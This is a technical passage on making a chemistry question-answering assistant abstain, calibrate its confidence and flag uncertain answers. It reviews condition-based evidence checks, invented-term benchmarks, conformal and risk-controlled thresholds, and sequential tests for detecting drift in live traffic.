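1. A language model rewrites the question or claim as a few short conditions, usually two to four, and marks the critical ones.
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence supports the condition, contradicts it, or does neither.
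3. For each condition, the program keeps the highest probability of support, s_sup, and the highest probability of contradiction, s_con. The condition counts as contradicted if s_con reaches a threshold, as supported if only s_sup does, and otherwise as missing.
4. Fixed rules combine the critical conditions. For a question, any contradicted condition gives "no". If there is none, one supported condition is enough for "yes", and otherwise the answer is "maybe". For a claim, the verdict "supported" requires support for every critical condition.
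5. The margin of a condition is m = s_sup − s_con. The confidence is the largest value of |m| among the critical conditions, and the system abstains if it is too low.

Take the question of whether 2% vinylene carbonate improves the cycle life of graphite cells at −20 °C. Suppose the retrieved paper says that graphite cells with 2% of the additive lasted longer than cells without it, but doesn't mention the temperature. With invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.8 for both support and contradiction, the result might look like this:

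| Critical condition | s_sup | s_con | Status | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The graphite cells contained 2% vinylene carbonate | 0.97 | 0.01 | Supported | 0.96 |
| They lasted more cycles than cells without it | 0.91 | 0.03 | Supported | 0.88 |
| The test took place at −20 °C | 0.04 | 0.02 | Missing | 0.02 |

The pipeline answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.96, even though nothing in the paper concerns −20 °C. The confidence comes from the largest margin, which belongs to the first condition, so the missing evidence for the third doesn't lower it. Abdaljalil and colleagues chose the largest margin so that a single clear contradiction would produce a confident "no". They mention the smallest margin as an alternative, which would be 0.02 here and make the assistant abstain. It seems sensible to use the largest margin for a "no", since one contradiction is enough, and the smallest for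 a "yes", since every condition must hold.

The rules also go wrong if the paper states that the cells ran at 25 °C. The NLI model would probably mark the third condition as contradicted, and the pipeline would answer "no", even though a test at 25 °C doesn't show that the additive fails at −20 °C. When the contradicted condition describes how the experiment was done, the pipeline should answer "the papers don't say". It should answer "no" only when the contradicted condition describes a result, for example if the paper reports a shorter cycle life.

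Checking one sentence at a time can miss evidence that is spread across several sentences. If one sentence gives 900 cycles with the additive and another gives 600 without it, neither sentence alone shows an improvement. Comparing each condition with a whole paragraph might help.

### Does abstaining halve the error?

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the pipeline with six language models. They report that abstaining often halves the error rate among the remaining answers, but their results for PubMedQA show no such drop at 80% or 90% coverage. In the table, the error at full coverage is 1 minus the published accuracy.

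| Model that writes the conditions | Error at full coverage | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.440 | 0.451 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.515 | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| DeepSeek | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| Mistral Large | 0.625 | 0.651 | 0.663 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.656 |

For all six models, the error was higher at 80% coverage than when the system answered every question. The increases are small, and chance could explain any one of them, because the accuracies are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions. But if the confidence score were useful, the error should have clearly fallen.

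On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence, the error fell from about 0.60 to 0.51 at 80% coverage. The area under the curve of error against coverage was about 0.22, which implies larger reductions at lower coverage. However, the published areas look too low. When the researchers forced the system to give a definite verdict on every claim, all its verdicts were wrong, so the area should have been 1, but the published values are 0.83 and 0.84.

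A more serious problem with the SciFact sample is that every claim in it must have had the same label. With the evidence check switched off, the system gave the same default answer to every claim and reached an accuracy of 1.0. The default suggests that the label was "not enough information". The macro-F1 of 0.333 is consistent with this. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of items given a label that deserve it with the share of items deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three possible labels, so the system scored 1 on one label and 0 on the other two.

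The other results fit this explanation. The full pipeline with GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 0.395. If all the claims have one label, F1 for that label is 2 × 0.395 / 1.395 = 0.566, and dividing by three gives 0.189, which is the published macro-F1. A sample like this shows only that the pipeline gave a verdict on about 60% of claims when it should have labeled the evidence insufficient, not whether it can distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones.

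Splitting questions into conditions didn't help on PubMedQA either. When the system treated each question as a single condition, accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.55 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.375 to 0.55 with Mistral Large. The study also concludes that abstention matters more than the choice of model. Its design tests this only weakly, because the same NLI model, trained on general text, judged the evidence in every run.

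The study therefore offers a clear procedure but little evidence that its confidence score works. The list of conditions may still be useful because it shows a chemist which part of an answer lacks support. Before using the score to make any decisions, the builder should test it on graded electrolyte questions and compare it with a version that doesn't split the questions.

### Names that refer to nothing

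The question "What concentration of fluoroxaline carbonate works best?" assumes that the compound exists. Tests with invented terms suggest that such wording is a large part of the problem. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created over 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones. Many were medical or scientific, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and "pericline circuit". They kept only names that never appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens.

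They then either asked models whether a term exists or asked a question that assumes it does. The table shows how often models failed to abstain on a sample of invented terms from medicine, science and law.

| Model | "Does the term exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
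| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |

Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" includes the name of a real drug, so a model could reasonably guess that it means a skin reaction to levamisole. A name can also refer to something real even if it is missing from a large collection of text.

Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented biomedical terms, MedGemma 4B failed 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B failed more often than the general model it came from, 76% to 67%. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which models abstained, and found that 11 still gave false information about related concepts.

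The gap between the two columns suggests a simple precaution, asking the model whether each unfamiliar name exists before asking it the user's question. Jung and Gonen didn't test this two-step procedure. It might reject real but obscure additives, because in their tests, models that abstained more on invented names also tended to abstain more on rare real ones.

Looking up a name is safer than relying on the model's memory. The assistant can extract the name of every compound, gene and paper from the question, then search a chemical database, a register of gene names or a bibliographic index. It should also search for synonyms and abbreviations, because a chemist may write "VC" for vinylene carbonate. If a name has no match but resembles a real one, such as the additive fluoroethylene carbonate, the assistant can ask whether the user meant that.

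Finding a name in a document doesn't show that the thing it names is real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania in 2024 and posted two fake studies of it on a preprint server. Within weeks, major chatbots were presenting it as real, and one gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*. The studies thanked a professor at the fictional Starfleet Academy, but a peer-reviewed paper still cited one of them. The journal retracted that paper only after *Nature* contacted it.

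In Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School says that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing. Google said the early answers about the fake illness came from older models. The chatbots have changed slowly since then. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* cites answers that *Nature* collected for an April 2026 feature. ChatGPT said the condition was probably made up, but Perplexity still described it as an emerging disease.

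A check that accepted any name found in a preprint would have accepted bixonimania. A better check requires an entry in a human-curated database or reports from at least two independent groups, and labels anything else as unconfirmed. If only one group has described a new additive, the assistant can say so and name the paper.

A question can also contain a false assumption about something real. "Why does vinylene carbonate dissolve graphite?" uses only real names, so every lookup succeeds. The assistant has to turn the assumption into a statement, "vinylene carbonate dissolves graphite", and check it against the retrieved passages before answering.

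### More searching, less abstaining

When the passages contain no answer, an assistant that can search repeatedly may search again. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured this on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable ones asked about unknown facts, contained false premises or left out necessary details.

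Access to search raised nine models' accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% and lowered their correct abstention by an average of 12.8%, both in relative terms. Most of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.7%, while average abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search is therefore worth using for most models, but it does little to help them recognise a question with no answer.

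Further searches bring less benefit. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped gaining accuracy after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse. It is therefore reasonable to limit the number of searches, and the builder can set the limit where accuracy levels off on the test questions.

The content of the passages affected abstention far more than the number of searches did. When all the relevant passages seemed to support some answer to an unanswerable question, models abstained 16% to 20% of the time, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Some of this difference may be due to the questions themselves, since famous unsolved problems are easier to recognise and more likely to have articles that describe them as unsolved.

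Passages of the second kind are rare because people mostly write about what they know. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial ones for each question, but average abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search often failed to rank them highly. Putting examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised abstention more, from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points. The electrolyte collection could also include recent reviews that list unsolved problems, so that a search on thirty-year batteries finds a statement that nobody has made one.

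### Changing the evidence to see whether the answer follows

A model may give an answer that matches a passage but comes from memory. One way to test for this is to change the passage. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names in both the question and the evidence with invented ones, then checks whether the answer changes in the same way.

Suppose a paper compares two salts, LiPF₆ and LiFSI, and a chemist asks which one conducted better. The model answers "LiFSI". A program then renames LiFSI as "Nova" and LiPF₆ as "Valdec" throughout and asks again. If the paper reports that LiFSI conducted better, the new answer should be "Nova", which translates back to LiFSI. If the paper doesn't report which was better, the model can't use what it learned about LiFSI in training, so it will probably give a different answer or "I don't know".

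The method repeats this with three sets of invented names and calculates

s = (number of translated answers that match the original) / 3

The system answers if s is at least 0.60, which means that at least two of the three answers must match.

With GPT-5.1, the translated answer matched the original 80% of the time when the passages supported the answer and 22% of the time when they only mentioned the relevant names. The gap was smaller when the replacements were other real names (69% against 48%), presumably because the model had also learned about those names in training.

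GPT-5.1 by itself abstained on 5% of a set of questions whose passages contained no valid answer. With this method, it abstained on 70% of them and on only 0.5% of a set of answerable questions. A competing method, which scores whether the evidence is sufficient, abstained on 71% of the first set but also on half of the answerable questions.

On 200 hard unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time, compared with 9% for agreement between repeated answers and 11% for the sufficiency score. However, Nguyen and colleagues had selected those questions because the other two methods both favoured answering them. A fairer comparison is with the four methods that played no part in the selection, the best of which abstained 31% of the time.

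None of the test sets was scientific, and the researchers note that the method is harder to apply where software can't reliably identify names. It also doesn't yet handle numbers or technical terms. Chemical names pose another problem because they carry information. A reader can tell from "LiFSI" that the salt contains lithium, but not from "Nova", so a correct answer that depends on this fact might fail the test. The builder could start with questions that compare named materials within one paper, where the names matter least.

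An answer that follows the evidence can still be false. For example, a chatbot that had retrieved the two fake studies of bixonimania could have passed the renaming test.

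## Choosing the threshold and watching it in use

Most of the checks described so far produce a number, such as a distance, an entropy or a probability that a passage supports a claim. The builder needs a threshold to turn that number into a decision. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The rule from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

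p − c(1 − p)

This is more than 0 only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the assistant should answer only if p is above 0.75, and with c = 9, only if p is above 0.9. Kalai and colleagues tested models at these two penalties. The rule is Chow's, with a penalty for declining of 1/(1 + c).

The builder can find c by asking the chemists what each outcome is worth. If a right answer saves half a day and a wrong one wastes a working week, c is 10 and the threshold is 0.91. The value of c can vary by question, because a wrong concentration may ruin an experiment, while a slightly wrong account of how a film forms may do little harm.

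The rule requires a probability, but most scores are not probabilities. An OOD score of 0.4 doesn't mean the answer has a 60% chance of being right. The usual remedy is to grade a few hundred answers and fit a curve that converts the score into the observed share of right answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* for the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, which judged whether its own answers to trivia questions were true. They used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With the raw judgements, the model answered 71% of the questions, got 36% of those wrong and had a negative average score. After a conversion based on 500 graded questions, it answered 20%, got 23% of those wrong and had a slightly positive average score.

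### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every possible threshold. To draw one, the builder sorts graded answers from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate for the first answer, the first two, and so on. The example below uses ten invented answers, and each block in the risk column stands for about 5%.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Total points if c = 3 |
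|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% | 2 |
| 0.91 | Right | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.88 | Right | 40% | 0% | 4 |
| 0.82 | Wrong | 50% | 20% ■■■■ | 1 |
| 0.77 | Right | 60% | 17% ■■■ | 2 |
| 0.70 | Right | 70% | 14% ■■■ | 3 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 80% | 25% ■■■■■ | 0 |
| 0.45 | Right | 90% | 22% ■■■■ | 1 |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 30% ■■■■■■ | −2 |

The cost rule sets the threshold at 0.75, at which the system answers six questions and scores 2 points. Answering only four would have scored 4 points, but with a sample of ten that difference is luck. With several hundred answers and well-calibrated confidence, the two methods should roughly agree.

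The average of the ten risks, 12.8%, approximates the area under the curve. If the score had put all seven right answers first, the average would have been 6.5%, so the score could be better. These averages can be used to compare scores only on the same set of answers, because a more accurate model has a lower curve even with a useless score.

The curve also goes down in places. A builder who wants a risk of at most 15% might choose 70% coverage, where one of the seven answers is wrong. But one error in seven answers is consistent with a true error rate as high as 52%.

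### Base rates

A threshold that looks good on a test set can behave very differently on real traffic, because the share of OOD questions is different. Suppose a gate catches 90% of OOD questions and wrongly stops 5% of in-scope ones. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| Share of questions that are OOD | OOD questions caught | In-scope questions stopped | Share of stopped questions that are OOD |
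|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |

If 5% of users' questions are OOD, about half of the questions the detector stops are in scope. This problem wouldn't show up on the suggested electrolyte test set for a topic detector. That set has 225 OOD questions and 250 in-scope ones, so 94% of the stopped questions would be OOD. The builder should estimate the real OOD share from user logs and use it to recalculate the share of stopped questions that are in scope.

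Whether such a gate is worth having also depends on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose c = 3, 5% of questions are OOD and the assistant gets 90% of in-scope questions right. An answer to an in-scope question then earns 0.6 points on average, so stopping 47.5 of them loses 28.5 points. If the assistant gets half of the OOD questions right, each answer to one loses 1 point on average, so catching 45 saves 45 points and the gate gains 16.5 points overall. If it gets 80% of the OOD questions right, each answer earns 0.2 points on average, so catching 45 loses another 9 points and the gate loses 37.5 points overall.

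### Combining signals with a calibrator

A calibrator is a small model that takes several signals and predicts whether an answer is right. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, built one for a BERT model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. They trained the BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopaedia passages. They tested on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other question sets, drawn from sources such as news articles and web searches.

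The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It had seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The researchers trained it on 1,600 graded SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other sets, never the one used in the test. The table shows coverage at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 combinations.

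| Source of the confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's top probability | 48% | 21% |
| The same, after also training the model on questions from the extra set | 52% | 23% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra set | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ordering of the same answers | 75% | 67% |

The extra set helped even though it came from a different domain than the test questions. When the model's top probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other sets. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone can't learn about this gap. With any unfamiliar set added, it can learn that the same probability corresponds to lower accuracy on unfamiliar material, and passage length helps it recognize such material. Without passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy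 fell to 52%.

The extra set helped most when it resembled the test set. For example, two sets that both used snippets from web pages helped with each other. No set helped much with questions that require combining several facts.

Stopping all OOD questions would have been too strict, since the model got between 40% and 48% right on four of the five other sets. The calibrator was also poor at recognising questions that the passage doesn't answer. On a test that included these, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 49% for always giving the most common response. A calibrator for the electrolyte assistant therefore needs training examples with missing evidence and invented additives.

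Models newer than BERT still have difficulty with new domains. Terven and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. They calibrated both judges on trivia, then applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The threshold was 0.65, so answering was worthwhile only if fewer than 35% of the answers were wrong.

| Judge | Trivia: coverage | Trivia: wrong answers | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: wrong answers |
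|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 40% | 23% | 21% | 63% |
| The trained copy | 41% | 16% | 15% | 46% |

On NQ-Open, both did worse than a system that never answers. The automatic grading accepted only exact matches, so it marked some correct answers wrong. Terven and colleagues found 19 such answers among the 75 NQ-Open responses they reviewed. Correcting these grades raised the trained judge's average score, but it was still negative.

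For the electrolyte assistant, the inputs could be the question's distance from the reference set, the result of the evidence check, the agreement between repeated answers and the answer's length. With only a few hundred graded answers, logistic regression is a safer choice than a large model. The builder should test the regression on a subject excluded from its training data, as with a probe on a hidden layer.

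### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a gate's threshold so that it rarely stops an in-scope question. It works with any score:

1. Choose e, the share of in-scope questions that the gate may stop, such as 0.05.
2. Collect M in-scope questions that played no part in building the score, such as 199.
3. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score in position (M + 1)(1 − e), rounded up if necessary, as the threshold. Here that is the 190th.
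5. Stop any new question with a higher score.

This works if the new in-scope question and the 199 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new question is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It scores above the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

SCOPE, the method by Li and colleagues that reads a hidden layer, uses a slightly looser bound on the probability of stopping an in-scope question:

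e + 1/(M + 1) = 0.05 + 1/200 = 0.055

The extra term leaves room for rounding. If a program used the 189th score instead of the 190th, a new question would exceed that score by ranking in the top 11 of 200 places, which is 5.5% of them.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 questions the builder might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the true rate for a single set, here a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. The true rate has a 90% chance of being between about 3% and 8%. Li and colleagues saw a similar spread in practice, from 1.1% to 8.6% on five datasets. To be 95% sure that the rate for a particular set is at most 5%, the builder can use the 195th score as the threshold. The gate will then stop only 2.5% of in-scope questions on average, but it will also catch fewer OOD ones.

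Conformal calibration does not guarantee that the gate will flag any particular share of OOD questions. In one of SCOPE's tests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84, yet at the calibrated threshold it flagged none of the OOD texts, because they scored higher than most in-scope texts but not higher than the top 5%.

The 5% guarantee also fails to hold when ordinary traffic changes. If a university gives its students access to the assistant, their questions may be in scope but worded differently from the 199 that the chemists supplied. The gate could then stop far more than 5% of them, just as a distance score stopped every paraphrase in SCOPE's test. Even if traffic stays the same, the 5% is an average over all users, so the gate might stop 1% of most people's questions and half of those from one laboratory that writes in an unusual style.

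### A guarantee on wrong answers

A similar method can limit the error rate among the answers that users see. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, take a target error rate α and an acceptable probability of failure δ, then do the following:

1. Fix a list of K possible thresholds before looking at any graded answers.
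2. For each threshold, count how many calibration answers it would let through and how many of those are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that has at most a δ/K chance of being too low.
4. Choose the threshold that lets through the most answers among those whose bound is at most α. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

The chance that any of the K bounds is too low is at most K × δ/K = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the method either finds no threshold or finds one whose true error rate is at most α.

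Suppose α is 10%, δ is 5% and there are ten thresholds, so each bound can fail with probability 0.005. One threshold lets through 300 answers, 12 of them wrong. A simple formula, Hoeffding's bound, gives

12/300 + √(ln(1/0.005) / (2 × 300)) = 0.04 + 0.094 = 0.134

which is too high. The exact bound for a proportion, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is 0.079, so the threshold passes. The exact bound also shows how much grading a strict target needs. With the same settings, certifying an error rate of 5% takes at least 104 answers with no errors among them, and certifying 1% takes 528.

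Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven models, with semantic entropy as the score. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives average results using the exact bound for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model | Error when answering everything | Target 5%: error | Target 5%: coverage | Target 10%: error | Target 10%: coverage |
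|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66% | 9.2% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39% | 9.0% | 61% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4% | 7.1% | 13% |

For Vicuna with a 5% error target, the method found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 divisions, and the average error in those was slightly above the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts "unattainable" as a success. But a builder who barely obtains a threshold for a weak model has reason to distrust it.

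The guarantee assumes, among other things, that future questions resemble the calibration questions and that the model stays the same. The calibration questions should therefore be a random sample of real questions. The 600-question test set would not be suitable, because its builder chose its proportions.

Another assumption is that the grading reflects what users mean by an error. Dong and Shinnou counted an open-ended answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. By that standard, "add 20%" might pass when the reference answer is "add 2%". Chemists would have to grade the electrolyte answers, or at least check the automatic grades.

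The third is that the builder fixes the thresholds in advance and divides δ among them. The experiments instead tested every observed score as a threshold and used the full δ each time, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the results in the table.

Such shortcuts can break a guarantee. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that also chooses the largest threshold that looks acceptable. They constructed a case with 25 calibration questions in which the true error is 20.8%, above the 20% target. The method fails because it can choose a threshold where the risk-coverage curve dips by chance, as it does at 70% coverage in the ten-answer example.

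The corrected method uses separate data to certify one safe threshold, then extends it by a limited number of steps. This can reduce coverage substantially. With Qwen2.5 32B on CommonsenseQA and a target error of 20%, the corrected method answered 78% of the questions, while the uncorrected one answered nearly all of them with an error of 16%. With Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, the corrected method answered only 0.4%, compared with 35% for the uncorrected one.

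A weaker guarantee may be an acceptable compromise. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested a method whose guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. On medical exam questions with a target error rate of 15%, the error rate was 13.8% and coverage was 59%.

### A test that runs after every question

These guarantees lapse when the questions change, so the builder needs to detect such changes. An ordinary significance test run every day would eventually raise a false alarm, because each run adds another chance of one. SCOPE instead uses a sequential test, which allows a check after every question.

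The test compares two rates at which the gate might stop questions: a baseline of 0.05 and an alternative of 0.30. The evidence for a change starts at 1. Each new question multiplies it by how much more likely the gate's decision is under the alternative:

- If the gate stops the question, the factor is 0.30/0.05 = 6.
- If the gate lets it through, the factor is 0.70/0.95 = 0.74.

If the baseline is correct, the average factor is

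0.05 × (0.30/0.05) + 0.95 × (0.70/0.95) = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average. If the gate stops fewer than 5% of questions, the average factor is below 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the evidence has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test runs. The builder can therefore raise an alarm at 100 and look as often as they like.

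If the first three questions are all stopped, the evidence reaches 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which is enough for an alarm. With the more careful baseline of 0.055, each stopped question multiplies the evidence by 5.45 and each other question multiplies it by 0.74, so stopping the first three still gives 162.

If the gate stops 30% of questions, the alarm sounds after about 14 questions on average. But if the rate has only doubled, from 5% to 10%, the evidence tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never sound. An alternative of 0.10, with factors of 2 and 0.95, would detect the doubling after about 220 questions. The builder has to choose the alternative before the test starts.

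### Adapting the test to a live service

SCOPE's experiments used separate streams of in-scope and OOD questions. In a live service, a shift to OOD questions may come after months of in-scope traffic, by which time the evidence is close to zero. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a standard remedy of resetting the evidence to 1 before each multiplication if it has fallen below 1.

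| | Evidence without the reset | Evidence with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 questions let through | 0.002 | 0.74 |
| After one stopped question | 0.01 | 6 |
| After two in a row | 0.08 | 36 |
| After three in a row | 0.48 | 216 |

With the reset, false alarms will eventually happen, and a limit of 100 guarantees only that they are at least 100 questions apart on average. An assistant that receives 1,000 questions a day would need a limit of 100,000 to guarantee an average of at least 100 days between false alarms. At that limit, seven stopped questions in a row would raise the alarm.

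Ordinary traffic already contains some OOD questions, so the gate stops more than 5% of it. In the example with 5% OOD questions, the gate stops 45 OOD and 47.5 in-distribution questions out of 1,000, or about 9%. With a baseline of 0.05, the false-alarm guarantee would not hold even if traffic stayed the same. A better baseline is the rate over several normal weeks, rounded up. With 0.10 as the baseline and 0.30 as the alternative, the factors are 3 and 0.78.

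One person asking seven questions in a row about sodium salts could also set off the alarm. Counting only each user's first question of the day would prevent this.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm shows that the gate is stopping more questions than usual, but not why. The builder should first check whether anyone has changed the software, then have a chemist read around 50 recently stopped questions.

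| What the check finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Most are in scope but worded differently | New users or a new way of asking | Collect new in-scope questions and recalibrate the gate |
| Most are about one neighbouring subject | Users want something that the assistant doesn't cover | Leave the threshold alone and decide whether to widen the scope |
| Most come from one account | A bot, an attack or one persistent user | Deal with that account |
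| The problem began with a software update | A new embedding model or a different way of preparing text | Undo the update, or recalculate the reference embeddings and recalibrate |

Raising the threshold until the alarm stops would be a mistake, because it would also let OOD questions through. If the traffic has changed, the guarantee on wrong answers no longer holds, so chemists need to grade a new sample before the builder relies on that guarantee again. After any change to the gate, the test restarts with the evidence at 1 and a newly measured baseline.

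The alarm can't detect a change that leaves the questions looking the same. If new measurements show that an accepted conductivity value is wrong, the assistant may start giving wrong answers to the same questions. To catch this, chemists can grade a random sample of answers each week, and the builder can run the same sequential test on the errors. With a usual error rate of 10% and an alternative of 20%, each wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 2 and each right one by 0.89.

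Running both tests also helps identify why performance has dropped. *WATCH* (2025), a monitoring method for deployed models, raises an alarm when performance drops and tracks the inputs separately. If the alarm sounds while the inputs look normal, the likely cause is concept shift. For the electrolyte assistant, that would mean updating the collection and leaving the gate as it is.

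## Refusing, flagging and other responses

When a check stops a question or rejects a draft answer, a plain refusal is the easiest reply to program, but it leaves out what the system found. For example, a chemist who asks about fluoroxaline carbonate needs to know that no database lists it, and one who asks about a paper published last month needs to know the collection's cutoff date.

### Matching the response to the problem

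The assistant has six main options, and the right one depends on why the check fired:

- Ask for a missing condition when the answer depends on it, such as the temperature in a question about conductivity.
- Search further when the answer probably exists somewhere the assistant hasn't looked.
- Pass the question to a tool when a calculation or a database lookup would settle it, or to a person when a mistake would be costly and somebody qualified is available.
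- Answer with a flag when the evidence supports most of the answer, or when it comes from outside the collection.
- Answer less specifically when the general finding has good support but the details don't.
- Refuse when none of these would give the user anything reliable, or when policy forbids an answer.

The first three responses can turn a question that the assistant can't answer into one that it can, so they should usually come first. They take time, but often less than an error would. Suppose a chemist asks for a conductivity without giving a temperature, and 25 °C and −20 °C are equally likely. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, an assistant that guesses the temperature averages at most 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 point. If it asks first and is then right 90% of the time, it averages 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points, minus a penalty for the interruption. With only two plausible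 temperatures, the assistant could also give both values without asking.

| Question | First response | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The in-scope question | Answer with references | If the gate stopped it by mistake, let the user confirm the subject and continue |
| The sodium question | Ask which solvent, because conductivity depends on it | Search outside the collection and flag that the collection covers only lithium |
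| The dose question | Say that the assistant doesn't handle medical questions, and refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor | – |
| The made-up additive | Look the name up in a chemical database | Say that there is no record of it, and ask whether the user meant fluoroethylene carbonate |
| The new paper | Search the web for the paper | Give the date when the collection closed and supply no figure |
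| The open question | Say that nobody has found such an electrolyte | Describe the longest published tests and how long they ran |

### Making a flag informative

A flag helps only if some answers don't have one. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, the reader can't use it to decide which to distrust. If the assistant flags only 20 answers, including 7 of the wrong ones, 35% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with under 4% of the others, so the reader knows which answers to check first.

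A warning should state what the evidence doesn't cover. A chemist who reads "the paper tested these cells at 25 °C, so the effect at −20 °C is a guess" knows what to look up or measure. "This answer may contain errors" is less useful because it applies to every answer. The warning should appear next to the claim, because someone who copies a figure into a notebook probably won't copy a note at the bottom of the page.

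Readers may not act on flags, so the builder should test whether they do. One test is to give two groups of chemists the same 40 answers, 10 of them wrong, and show the flags to only one group. Each chemist then says which answers they would use in an experiment. If the flags work well, the group that sees them will use far fewer of the wrong answers and almost as many of the right ones. If its use of both falls by the same amount, the flags are only making the chemists more suspicious of all the answers.

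### Giving a less specific answer

A long answer usually mixes solid claims with doubtful ones, so refusing the whole of it wastes the solid ones. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful detail with a broader claim that is more likely to be true. The method has four stages:

1. The model writes an answer as usual.
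2. It splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact.
3. It gives every claim a confidence. For each claim below a threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and gives those a confidence too. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
4. The model joins the remaining claims into a readable text.

Here is how this might work for one claim about an additive, with invented confidences.

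| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The additive raised capacity after 500 cycles from 71% to 88% | 0.55 |
| The additive raised capacity after 500 cycles by more than 10 percentage points | 0.74 |
| The additive raised capacity after 500 cycles | 0.93 |
| Nothing | – |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 lets the reader learn that the additive helped by more than 10 points, rather than only that it helped.

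To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many things a claim could be true of:

I(c) = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information. In this study, coverage means the share of information kept rather than the share of questions answered.

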